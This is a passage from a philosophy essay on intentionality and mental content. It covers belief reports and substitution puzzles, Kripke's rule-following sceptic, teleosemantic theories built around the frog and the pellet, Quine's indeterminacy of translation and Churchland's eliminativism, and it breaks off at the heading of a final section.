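People do sometimes accept the conclusion about Lois. "Clark Kent is someone who Lois believes can fly" sounds true, though slightly misleading. The name "Clark Kent" is the speaker's choice and falls outside the part of the sentence that gives Lois's belief. Similarly, Lois has never heard of the planet Krypton, so she does not hope that someone born on Krypton will rescue her, but there is someone born on Krypton who she hopes will rescue her. Philosophers call such reports *de re* ("about the thing") and ordinary ones *de dicto*. The puzzle concerns *de dicto* reports.

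### The same failures without minds

Both failures also occur in sentences that are not about minds. Suppose there are nine planets, so that the number of planets is three squared. It is contingent that the number of planets is nine, since there could have been more or fewer. If we replace "the number of planets" with "three squared", we get the false conclusion that it is contingent that three squared is nine. Existential generalisation also fails, since there could be a unicorn in the garden although there is no unicorn that could be there.

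Logicians call contexts like these intensional, with an "s", a word easily confused with "intentional". *Intencionalidad y filosofía analítica* argues that Chisholm's theory identifies the two merely because they sound alike. Chisholm could paraphrase talk of a cash register that "knows" sums to avoid the word "knows", but scientists can hardly do without laws of nature, which also create intensional contexts. Even if everything that has one property happens to have another, a law about the first need not be a law about the second.

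Some reports of intentional states also lack the logical feature. Seeing someone is surely directed at something. But the French novelist Romain Gary also published as Ajar, and anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, whether or not she knew it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, the logical test is neither necessary nor sufficient for aboutness.

Sentences about belief seem to be more sensitive to wording than sentences about necessity. "Necessarily, Superman is Superman" stays true if we replace the second "Superman" with "Clark Kent", because on Kripke's view both names refer to the same man in every possible situation. "Lois believes that Superman is Superman" does not seem to stay true after the same change. Even replacing a word with a synonym can matter. Someone might doubt that everyone believes all lawyers are attorneys without doubting that everyone believes all lawyers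 are lawyers. But this sensitivity is not unique to sentences about the mind, because sentences about names can have it too. "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli", the painter's other name.

### What the that-clause contributes

A report of belief or desire specifies an attitude and its content, which is given by a that-clause. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between the attitudes with a shopping list. A customer uses the list to decide what to put in his basket, while a detective following him might write an identical list to record what he buys. If the list and the basket do not match, the customer should change the basket and the detective should change the list. Similarly, a desire and a belief can have the same content. The accounts that follow disagree about what that content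 is.

Frege distinguished a name's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. He held that inside a that-clause a name refers to its usual sense. "Superman" in the report about Lois therefore refers to one way of thinking of the man, and "Clark Kent" would refer to another. On Frege's account, Lois believes that Superman can fly but does not believe that Clark Kent can. He can also keep the rule about swapping names, because the two names do not stand for the same thing in the that-clause.

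The main difficulty is that people who report beliefs often do not convey how the believer thinks of the thing the belief is about. If Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", he thinks of himself as "I", but Alice does not think of him that way. The many people who believe in Bob Smith need not all think of him in the same way either. One reply, which *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* suggests for attitude reports generally, is that a report can be true if the believer accepts a proposition suitably related to the one in the that-clause. It is hard to say how close the relation must be. If it is enough that both propositions concern the same man, then Lois does believe that Clark Kent can fly, because she believes that Superman can.

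Philosophers who follow Russell hold that the that-clauses in "Lois believes that Superman can fly" and "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" both contribute the man himself and the property of being able to fly. On the simplest version of this view, the two reports attribute the same belief, so both are true. John Perry's distinction between what a person believes and how she believes it explains why Lois is not irrational. She accepts the proposition when she grasps it in one way and rejects it when she grasps it in another, and she would be irrational only if she accepted and rejected it while grasping it in the same way. The report about Clark Kent would then be true but misleading, just as it is misleading to say that someone is sober today when he is sober every day.

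The comparison with John is not very convincing. People who hint that John drinks know they are hinting, but almost nobody who denies that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly thinks the denial is false. The simple view also makes it harder to explain what people do by citing their beliefs. If Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong, we would expect her to ask him to move the heavy boxes in her office, but she does not.

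Mark Crimmins and Perry tried to keep both Russell's propositions and Frege's verdict. They proposed that someone who reports a belief tacitly refers to the believer's way of grasping the proposition. Lois grasps it in her "Superman" way, so it is true that she believes Superman flies and false that she believes Clark flies. But no word in the sentence refers to a way of grasping anything. Many philosophers of language want to trace whatever a sentence expresses to some part of it, because otherwise "2 + 2 = 4" could express, in the right conversation, that the speaker is going to the shops. Goodman and Lederman also give names no meaning beyond their bearers. They hold that someone who says Lois knows that Superman flies but not that Clark flies is usually right, because the context shifts halfway through the sentence. They acknowledge that such shifts need limits, since without limits a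 theory of belief or knowledge could explain away anything.

Kripke argued that the trouble comes from the ordinary practice of reporting beliefs, rather than from theories of names. Pierre, a Frenchman, hears about a beautiful city and accepts "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a dreary part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating anything, and accepts "London is not pretty". He has not changed his mind about the city he heard about in France. Translating his French gives "Pierre believes that London is pretty", and his English gives "Pierre believes that London is not pretty". Both reports use the name "London", so a difference between names cannot explain the conflict. *Frege's Puzzle and In-Between Cases of Believing* (2011) rejects the common assumption in this debate that a belief report must be definitely true or false once we have settled how to read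 it. Rejecting it seems reasonable in Pierre's case, since his friends could describe his situation completely without settling whether he believes that London is pretty.

Robert Stalnaker and Lewis identified a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If Superman is Clark Kent in every possible world, he can fly in exactly the worlds where Clark Kent can, so the two reports about Lois have the same content and are true or false together. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this account they are all the same proposition. A five-year-old who believes that two and two make four would therefore believe that arithmetic is incomplete, a theorem she cannot understand. Mellor (1984) observes that the account would suit ideal computers, but people work out truth-conditions slowly and make mistakes. He concludes that one person can have several representations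 of the same state of affairs without realising it.

Another approach replaces propositions with sentences. Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine considered the view that believing is a relation to a sentence, so that Lois "believes-true" the words "Superman can fly". She can believe-true this sentence while rejecting "Clark Kent can fly". Alonzo Church objected that a Lois who spoke only German would have the same belief without being related to any English sentence. A mouse that fears a cat is also a problem for the view, because the mouse has no language. Quine replied that we can describe the mouse as fearing-true an English sentence, just as we can call a prehistoric ocean current clockwise although there were no clocks. But the clock only helps us describe the current's direction, whereas the mouse is supposed to be related to the sentence, and it is still unclear what that relation is.

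Donald Davidson started from reports of speech. He read "Galileo said that the earth moves" as two sentences, "Galileo said that. The earth moves." The word "that" points to the reporter's own utterance of the second sentence, and the report is true if Galileo once said something that matches it. The report about Lois becomes "Lois believes that. Superman can fly." The reports about Superman and Clark Kent point to different utterances, so one can be true and the other false. But the same reasoning implies that "Lois believes that Superman can fly" does not follow from an earlier utterance of the same words. Davidson's defenders can avoid this by having "that" point to a type of utterance instead of a particular one. A more serious difficulty is that Lois, unlike Galileo, may never have said anything on the subject, so it is not clear what in her matches the reporter's words.

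Hartry Field took the object of Lois's belief to be a sentence in her head. On this view, she believes that Superman can fly because her brain contains a sentence-like representation with that meaning, which plays the role of a belief in her reasoning and conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes the general form of such theories, on which believing that Elvis is dead and regretting that he is dead are different relations to the same representation. Lois has a representation containing her mental name for Superman but lacks the corresponding one for Clark Kent. Field can therefore agree with Frege that she believes Superman can fly but doesn't believe Clark Kent can, provided that a true report has to match the representation as well as the man. Pierre's case can be explained similarly, since he has two mental names for London.

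The proposal has trouble with beliefs people have never thought about. Five minutes ago you presumably believed there was no pink elephant in your room, but it is hard to accept that your brain contained a sentence about it. Field also needs to explain what gives a sentence in the head its meaning, which is a large part of the problem that content poses for physicalism.

### Propositions and numbers

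Field developed his view in response to what he called Brentano's problem. Moran (1996) quotes his statement of the problem in full in *Brentano's Thesis*.

1. Believing and desiring appear to relate people to propositions, which are not linguistic things.
2. A materialist who accepts this appearance has to show that these relations are not irreducibly mental.
3. Brentano thought that nobody could do so, and concluded that materialism is false.

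Moran argues that Brentano never held that intentionality relates people to propositions, or that materialism is false. He thinks the usual picture of Brentano comes mainly from Chisholm. But whatever Brentano held, there is still a problem about how a physical being can be related to a proposition. A woman who stands near a train or hears it is physically related to it. A proposition has no location and emits no signals, so her brain can't be related to it in either of these ways. *From Tracking Relations to Propositional Attitudes* remarks that we rarely describe anything other than minds as related to propositions.

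Physics also describes things by relating them to abstract objects. A cup of tea may have a temperature of 60°C, and the number 60 is as abstract as any proposition, but nobody thinks the tea must interact with it. Paul Churchland, Davidson and Stalnaker have all compared propositions with numbers in this way. Numbers are useful for describing temperatures because their order matches a physical order. If one cup has a higher number than another, heat flows from the first to the second when they touch. The number is an index, a label whose place among other labels lets us predict how the tea will behave.

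Propositions can index beliefs in the same way because they stand in logical relations to one another. The proposition that the train is late and the proposition that the café will be full if the train is late together imply that the café will be full. A woman who believes the first two will tend to come to believe the third. By assigning propositions to her brain states, we can predict how those states will affect one another and what she will do, without having to suppose that she is in contact with a proposition.

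I think this reply removes the worry about abstract objects, but the analogy with temperature is limited in three ways. First, logic matches thought imperfectly, as Mellor's point about slow and fallible thinkers shows, whereas heat reliably flows from hotter things to colder ones. Second, indexing a state is different from saying what it is about. The belief that the train is late is about a train and may be false, while tea at 60 degrees is not about the number 60 and cannot be wrong. Third, physicists can say which physical property of the tea gives it a higher number than the milk, and a physicalist must similarly say which physical facts make "the train is late" the right label for a brain state rather than another.

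### Quine's double standard

Quine doubted that there are enough physical facts to settle which label for a belief or desire is right. He agreed with Chisholm that there is "no breaking out of the intentional vocabulary", since any attempt to define "believes" uses "means", "refers to" or another intentional term. He thought we must therefore either treat intentional words as indispensable, accept a separate science of intention and reject physicalism, or accept physicalism and conclude that those words have no scientific basis. Chisholm chose the first option and Quine chose the second.

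In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine held that talk of beliefs is indispensable in practice, but that a strict account of what there is should mention only people's physical make-up and behaviour. He called this policy a double standard. It lets us go on saying what people believe in daily life and whenever we need to predict or persuade one another. He compared reporting a belief to acting, because the reporter imagines herself in the believer's position and says what she would say there. How well this works depends on her purposes. The comparison fits the case of Pierre, since an English speaker could play his part in two ways.

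The double standard may not be stable. We can use reports of Lois's beliefs to predict, for example, that she will call for Superman and not for Clark Kent when she falls off a building. Anyone who holds that such reports describe nothing real has to explain why they are so useful for prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this question about Dennett's treatment of intentional language as a useful way of predicting behaviour. Most physicalists have instead rejected Quine's choice and tried to show how a physical thing can be about something.

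### Whether thought or speech comes first

Chisholm and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars debated Quine's question from another direction in letters published in 1958. According to Tsuchiya, in *Meaning and Intentionality*, both denied that a purely behavioural vocabulary could replace "thinks" and "believes", but they disagreed about whether to explain the meaning of words in terms of thoughts.

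Chisholm held that we must explain the meaning of words in terms of thoughts. In *Perceiving*, he tested a definition of Carnap's on which the meaning of "Hund" for Karl, a German speaker, is the condition that something must fulfil for Karl to be willing to call it "Hund". If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog, he will call it "Hund", so the fox fulfils the condition. We could say instead that Karl must *believe* the thing fulfils the condition, but then we have used "believe" to explain meaning and cannot use meaning to explain belief. Chisholm quotes the philosopher John Hospers, who compared the way sentences get their meaning from thoughts to the way the moon gets its light from the sun.

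Sellars reversed the order in a story about people who could talk about public things and about what one another's words meant, but who had no notion of thoughts. One of them, Jones, notices that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. To explain this, he proposes that people have inner episodes that resemble speech and lead to it, and he applies to these episodes the words "means" and "about", which people had used only of speech. People later learn to report their own inner episodes without inferring them from behaviour. Sellars also held that "'Hund' means dog" tells an English speaker that "Hund" does the job in German that "dog" does in English, and that it does not state a relation between a word and something else. If the same is true of thoughts, saying what someone thinks classifies her inner episode by the job it does, and Brentano's problem does not arise in Field's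 form.

Sellars's claim is about how people come to understand talk of thoughts, and it is compatible with thoughts causing speech. Physicists modelled the molecules of a gas on bouncing balls, but gases existed before balls did. So the fact that dogs want to go out is not a direct objection, although Sellars still needs to explain what we mean when we say that a dog wants something. Gauker (2026) argues that Sellars modelled thoughts only on speech that people direct at themselves, and so neglected how they communicate with one another.

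I think Sellars can answer Chisholm's point about where meaning comes from, but Karl's fox is still a problem for him. The job of "Hund" is to apply to dogs, and Karl has applied it to a fox. Sellars has to explain, without relying on what Karl believed, why this was a mistake and not part of the word's job. He replies that a word's job depends on the rules of the language and not only on what speakers are disposed to say. A physicalist then still has to explain the rules.

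Jones also has a theory of sensations, which he models on physical objects rather than on speech. He proposes that when someone seems to see a red triangle, she is in a state that resembles, in some respects, a red triangular physical surface. Sellars therefore thought that sensations and thoughts pose separate mind-body problems.

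## The problem that content poses for physicalism

Sellars explained Karl's mistake about the fox by appealing to the rules for using "Hund". A physicalist must also say which physical facts make a rule require some things and forbid others. The same question arises for thoughts that nobody puts into words.

Suppose a woman looks over a hedge on a dark night, sees a horse, and thinks that there is a cow in the field. On the simplest physical account, the brain state involved in this thought, S, is about whatever causes it. Both cows and horses on dark nights cause S, so S is about cows-or-horses-on-dark-nights. The horse in the field fits that description, so her thought is true. The same reasoning applies to anything else that causes S, so on this account nobody could think anything false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. Philosophers call it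 the disjunction problem, because the account replaces "cow" with a list of alternatives joined by "or".

Many physical things carry information. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years, and certain spots mean that a child has measles. But this "natural meaning" leaves no room for error, because if the child does not have measles, her spots never meant that she did. The sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false, and it has its meaning because people use it to express thoughts. Thoughts cannot all get their content this way, because explaining thoughts by further thoughts leads to a regress, as Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*. A physicalist also has to distinguish a false thought from something that is not a thought about anything. Millikan (1991) argues in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics* that no single relation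 between a thinker and her surroundings can account for this difference. If S represents cows only when it stands in a certain relation to a cow, then without a cow it does not represent cows at all, so it cannot represent them falsely.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke developed a more radical worry, that there may be no fact of any kind about what a person means. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should answer 5 if you are using "plus" as you always have. He suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quaddition*, a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about you should make it false.

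Your past sums do not refute the sceptic, because they all fit quaddition too. Nor does it help to say that you learned a general method, which is to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. The sceptic will reply that by "count" you meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 when one of the original heaps had 57 or more things in it. A special feeling does not help either. Even if you had a particular headache whenever you saw a plus sign, nothing about the headache would make 125 the right answer.

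According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows you access to all the facts about your behaviour and your mind that might bear on the question, so poor memory or limited self-knowledge cannot explain a failure to answer it. If you still cannot find the fact that made it addition, he concludes, there is no such fact. He then argues that if there was none in the past, there is none now, and nobody means anything by any word. Paul Boghossian observed that the argument uses only the fact that words have content, so it works equally well against thoughts. It therefore also applies to the sentences that Field supposed people have in their heads.

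Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and, on Wittgenstein's behalf, offered a way to live with the argument. On this proposal, we may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases, even though no fact about Jones makes this true. Boghossian and others object that the proposal assumes it can be correct or incorrect to say that Jones means addition. The sceptic's argument applies to that correctness too.

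### What people would say and what they should say

A physicalist will naturally look to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody strikes it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, perhaps you meant addition because you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked you for 68 + 57. Kripke objected that dispositions pick out the wrong function and that they are the wrong kind of fact.

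Dispositions pick out the wrong function partly because they are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you are not disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for such numbers, and then your dispositions fit both. People are also disposed to make mistakes. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions settle what he means, he means a function that gives 28 for these numbers, and his answer is correct. This is the same disjunction problem as in the horse example.

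In reply to the point about finitude, Simon Blackburn argued that an ordinary glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without being a different sort of thing, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion.

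Jared Warren (2020) addressed the problem of error by proposing that Jones means addition if she reliably gives the sum in normal situations, when she is sober, rested and clear-headed. One objection, from the encyclopedia entry, is that she might satisfy this condition while meaning some other function and making mistakes in computing it. That seems too quick, because Warren proposes that meaning addition consists in satisfying the condition. Smith is a harder case for Warren, since Smith may be sober, rested and consistently wrong. Smith would probably correct himself if someone showed him two heaps of nineteen apples, but Warren would have to explain why this disposition counts for more than Smith's disposition to write 28.

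Lewis thought that continuing to add as the numbers get big really is going on in the same way, and that quadding is not. So he took addition to be the more natural thing to mean, and he held that when use doesn't settle what people mean, they mean the more natural thing. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness applies both to physical properties, such as being green, and to arithmetical functions.

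Kripke's other complaint is that a disposition is a fact about what you *will* say, whereas what you mean settles what you *should* say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning is normative in this way. *Going on as one ought* lists some who think its normativity rules out a naturalistic account, some who think the two are compatible, and some who deny that meaning is normative at all. Those who deny it can say that "blue" is correct of some things and not others without there being anything speakers ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only a hypothetical "should" in mind, meaning that you should answer 125 *if* you want to go on using "plus" as before. A physicalist can accept this, because "you should change the oil if you want the engine to last" requires nothing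 beyond the physical facts about engines. The complaint that dispositions pick out the wrong function seems to me more serious, because it does not depend on whether meaning is normative.

Some philosophers conclude that nobody can explain meaning in other terms. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state unlike any other, and called it desperate. Boghossian is more sympathetic to the idea, at least for thoughts. He argues from the point about finitude that, if there are definite facts about meaning, they do not even supervene on facts of other kinds. If he is right, physicalism is false for a reason unrelated to how anything feels. A physicalist could instead hold that the physical facts settle what people mean although nobody can explain how, but most physicalists who write about content have tried to explain it.

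### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers who try to explain content in physical terms often begin with frogs. A frog snaps its tongue at flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past at the right speed. Before each snap, its eye sends a signal to its brain. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if the signal is about flies or food, but merely unlucky if it is about small, dark, moving things. Philosophers hope that an account of what the frog's signal is about can be extended to human thoughts, such as a thought about a cow.

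The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from natural meaning, which he called indication.

1. A state R indicates C if C is the case and, in the right background conditions, R makes it certain that C is the case.
2. Nothing can indicate what is not so, so indication alone does not allow for error.
3. A thing can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so, as a broken fuel gauge does.
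4. R therefore represents C if its function is to indicate C, and R misrepresents when it occurs without C.

A gauge gets its function from its makers, and a natural state gets its function from evolution or learning. But knowing that the frog's signal got its function this way does not settle what the function is. If the small, dark, moving things in the ancestral pond were all flies, the signal indicated both flies and small, dark, moving things, and its function could be to indicate either. Dretske noticed the problem in bacteria that carry tiny magnets, which lead them down towards mud without oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate a lack of oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

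In 1986 Dretske answered that an animal can represent something definite only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. The animal's state would then not have the function of indicating any fixed list of nearer causes, such as magnetic fields or patterns of light. On this view, if the frog's snapping is purely instinctive, its signal does not misrepresent the pellet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that this seems to rule out error in any innate sensory system. Dretske later appears to have dropped the requirement except for content that explains behaviour.

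Fodor objected that learning does not settle the content either. Even on the last day of her lessons, a child learning about cows might have responded the same way to a horse on a dark night, so we could say that she learned to represent cows-or-horses. If we answer that her teacher meant cows, we explain the content of her state by the content of the teacher's intention. Dretske can reply that content depends on the consequences of her behaviour, not on the teacher's intentions. A state comes to control behaviour because the behaviour succeeds when what the state indicates is the case, and trying to get milk from a horse on a dairy farm fails. But indication requires certainty, and if the child's state sometimes occurred without a cow, it is not clear that it ever indicated cows. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with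 function fails, but that parts of the failure suggest a better theory.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor did without functions and asked how the causes of a state depend on one another.

1. It is a law that cows cause S.
2. Horses on dark nights also cause S, but only because cows do. If cows did not cause it, a horse that looked like a cow would not cause it either.
3. The reverse is not true. If the woman had better eyesight, horses would no longer cause S, but cows still would.
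4. S is therefore about cows, and when a horse causes it, the woman is mistaken.

The dependence has to hold at a single time, not just in the past. A dog may salivate at a bell only because it first salivated at food, but its salivation does not represent food.

According to Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies*, Fodor's principle implies that the frog responds to pellets because it responds to flies, and not the other way round, so snapping at a pellet would be a mistake. But it is hard to see why the dependence should run only one way. The frog cannot tell a pellet moving at the right speed from a fly, so a change in its eyes that stopped it responding to one would stop it responding to the other. Both responses seem to depend on a response to small, dark, moving things. If so, the signal is about those things and the frog is not mistaken. If flies came to look different, the frog would still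 respond to the old pattern of light on its retina, so the signal may instead be about patterns of light.

A person can detect cows by sight, sound, smell or hearsay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that there may therefore be no single law linking cows to the mental symbol S on which all the other laws depend. Microelectrodes in the brain could also presumably cause S whether or not cows could. The most persistent objection is that the dependence itself needs explaining. Horses cause S only because cows do, and the obvious reason is that S means *cow* and the person mistakes the horse for a cow. Fodor thought he only had to say that the dependence holds, not why. But if it holds because of what S means, a physicalist cannot use it to explain what S means.

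### Biological functions

Ruth Millikan's theory is mainly about how an animal uses a signal. She distinguishes the system that produces the signal, here the frog's visual system, from the system that responds to it, which aims and fires the tongue.

1. A system's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why systems of that kind survived and spread.
2. The tongue system's function is to provide the frog with food.
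3. On the occasions when ancestral frogs fed themselves by snapping, the signal occurred where there was food.
4. The signal is therefore about food, and when a pellet causes it, it is false.

A signal can have a content even if it is often false. Papineau illustrates this with the alarm call that vervet monkeys give for eagles. Suppose that most of these calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. A false alarm only makes the monkeys glance upwards, while missing an eagle could get one of them killed. The call is still for eagles, since the monkeys benefit from it only when there is an eagle, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs although most sperm never do.

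One objection is that natural selection cannot distinguish "food" from "food or pellet", because before there were pellets, frogs with either signal would have snapped on the same occasions. Millikan can answer that pellets have never fed a frog, so they don't help explain why snapping was useful. A harder question is which benefit of snapping determines what the signal is about. The frog catches a fly, the fly reaches its stomach, nutrients enter its blood, and the frog reproduces. The signal could be about flies, stomach-fillers, nutrients or anything that helps frogs to have offspring.

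Papineau answers that each part of an animal has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, although this also helps to deliver oxygen. The prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught a flying insect, even if the frog then fails to swallow it, so the signal is about a flying insect. Papineau had argued in 2003 that the signal has no definite content, but he changed his mind because of Karen Neander's idea of a specific function.

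Neander concluded that the signal is about something small, dark and moving. She held that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The frog's visual system cannot detect whether a thing is nutritious, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for detecting that. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no error, but a frog with a damaged thalamus (a relay station in the brain) that snaps at an experimenter's hand has misrepresented the hand. Neander argued that explanations in vision science need contents of this kind. Papineau replies that she wrongly assumes that unhelpful surroundings alone cannot make a healthy animal malfunction.

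Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red things and approach them. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in them means *no snorf here*, although they may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Papineau thinks it seems wrong only because we imagine the kimu using their eyes for many purposes, as we do. If they did, he would agree that they represent red.

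Another well-known objection comes from Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson that comes into existence by accident. Swampman would behave just as Davidson does, but he has no evolutionary history, so his parts have no functions in Millikan's sense and his brain states are not about anything. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuition that he has thoughts is wrong, just as people in 1700 would have been wrong to think that there could be water without H2O. Bence Nanay instead defines a trait's function by how it would help the animal, not by its history, so Swampman's parts can have functions.

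Extending these theories from frogs to people is harder. Papineau begins with desires, which he takes to be about the results they have the function of producing. A belief is then true in the conditions that guarantee that actions based on it will satisfy the desire. Suppose the woman at the hedge wants milk and goes into the field with a pail. She will succeed only if there is a cow, so on this view her thought was about a cow and she was wrong. But she also has to believe that the gate is open and that she knows how to milk, and the truth of any one belief doesn't guarantee success. People can also want things that no desire has ever brought about, such as sunny weather. Papineau could answer that they build such desires out of concepts that get their content from simpler ones, though according to the encyclopedia the details still need working out.

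Theories that explain content by what a state tracks also have difficulty allowing that people could be consistently wrong in the same way. For example, Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, suggests that nothing may really be coloured, in which case colour experiences would always be mistaken.

### Whether functions answer Kripke

Millikan (1990), in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox", acknowledged that a naturalist must answer Kripke's sceptic. Her example is a male hoverfly, which chases a passing female by turning at an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. He cannot state this rule, and it covers angles that no hoverfly has ever had to use. Following it is nevertheless his biological purpose, because that is how his ancestors caught their mates, and it remains his purpose even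 if he is sick and turns the wrong way. On this account, people's purposes can also cover cases that no one has dealt with, and people can fail to achieve them, which simple dispositions did not allow.

The sceptic can propose another rule that differs only at angles no successful hoverfly has ever met. Millikan replies that this rule does not explain the ancestors' success, because the exception played no part in it. This is a good reply, but it relies on one explanation being better than another that fits all the same cases. That is close to Lewis's claim that adding is more natural than quadding, and it needs the same defence. Millikan also has to show how people acquire a purpose as specific as adding, which evolution did not give them.

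### How scientists assign content

Allen thinks philosophers have spent too long on the frog. In his view, scientists do not dispute what its signal means, because biologists have no particular use for an answer. Biologists do assign meanings to chickens' alarm calls, such as "avian predator present". A chicken gives this call only when other chickens are nearby to benefit, but biologists do not include the other chickens in its meaning. They therefore distinguish what a call means from what causes it and from everything that has to be true for it to be useful. Allen suggests judging theories of content by the success of the sciences that use them.

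Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) presents an influential recent theory of this kind. It applies to the brain states that cognitive scientists use to explain behaviour, not directly to beliefs. For these states to have content, the system must meet three conditions.

1. It produces some outcome robustly, which means in response to several kinds of input and in varied circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify.
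2. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised the outcome.
3. The system produces the outcome by using relations between its inner parts and the world. A part may correlate with something, or the parts may be related to one another as things in the world are. For example, a rat finds its way using brain cells whose connections mirror the layout of places.

On Shea's account, the content of a state depends on the relations that explain how the system achieves its outcomes. The account does not require separate producers and consumers, which are hard to find in a brain where most parts both send and receive signals.

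Michael Rescorla (2021) thinks that Shea's conditions are too easy to meet, and a plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light does meet the first. Todd Ganson (2021) doubts that Shea's distinction between representational and non-representational systems matters for explanation, and Frances Egan (2020) questions how useful such explanations are. Shea has answered some of these criticisms. Ganson also argues that Neander's theory cannot account for the way people see distance, because some of the cues they use correlate with distance without being effects of it. *Seeing Past Causes*, a thesis by Collier, compares Neander's view with one on which a state's function is to vary with what it represents, whether or not that thing causes it. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* notes that Neander's theory covers only simple, non-conceptual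 cognition, in the hope that this will eventually help with the rest.

Content pragmatists avoid much of this debate by holding that a state's content depends partly on the purposes of the scientists who describe it. In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) doubts that this position is stable and thinks that, when challenged, it turns into dualism, eliminativism or naturalism about content. The difficulty for a physicalist is that the scientists' purposes also have content, which nobody else's purposes could explain.

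### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn the language of an isolated people. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" or "stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit as well, since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. She could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but first she has to translate "same". If she translates it as "belongs with", then "undetached parts" will also fit the answers. Quine argued that linguists could write conflicting translation manuals that each fit everything people say and do. He thought there was no further fact about which manual is right.

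Quine relied only on evidence from behaviour. The theories described above also use causes, laws and evolutionary history, but these do not obviously help. Whenever a rabbit causes a thought, so do its undetached parts, and our ancestors never ate one without the other. A comment on the philosophy blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* makes the same point about thoughts of cows, and says that no existing naturalistic theory can exclude Quine's alternatives. A follower of Lewis could say that rabbits are more natural things to think about than stages of rabbits. That might remove the indeterminacy, but the theory of naturalness would then be responsible, rather than the frog's history or the laws about cows.

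I think physicalists can tolerate this indeterminacy better than the one at the start of this section. People who want a rabbit and people who want a set of undetached rabbit parts will set the same snare and be pleased or disappointed on the same occasions. But if there were no fact about whether the woman's thought was about cows or about cows-or-horses, there would be no fact about whether she was wrong.

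### Eliminating beliefs

Paul Churchland drew a more drastic conclusion from the failure to fit beliefs into a physical account. In a 1981 paper, he argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. It contains laws, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Theories can be false. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, which they later decided did not exist, and Churchland thought the same may well happen with beliefs. He noted that folk psychology does not explain sleep, mental illness or how people learn, that it has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and that nobody has been able to connect it with neuroscience. His view is stronger than Quine's double standard, because he thought people might one day stop using the old vocabulary even in daily life.

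The main reply to Churchland's eliminativism is that folk psychology works. Fodor pointed out that if someone agrees over the telephone to give a lecture in a distant city next Tuesday, you can predict where she will be on Tuesday. Nobody could do this by studying her neurons. Churchland could answer that false theories also make good predictions, as Earth-centred astronomy did. But that astronomy predicted the positions of a few bright objects, while folk psychology covers almost everything that people do and say. Folk psychology doesn't have to explain sleep, just as a theory of tides doesn't have to explain rainbows. Its lack of connection with neuroscience doesn't show that there are no beliefs, since comfortable chairs exist even though no science has a law about them.

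Other critics say that eliminativism refutes itself, since Churchland seems to believe a theory on which there are no beliefs. He compared them to a defender of vital spirit who says that anyone who denies its existence must be dead. This is a fair answer to the simplest form of the objection. But Churchland also says that folk psychology is *false*, and only things with content can be false. If he gives up content altogether, he needs some replacement for truth and falsity to state his own view, and neuroscientists have not yet supplied one.

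### A problem or a mystery

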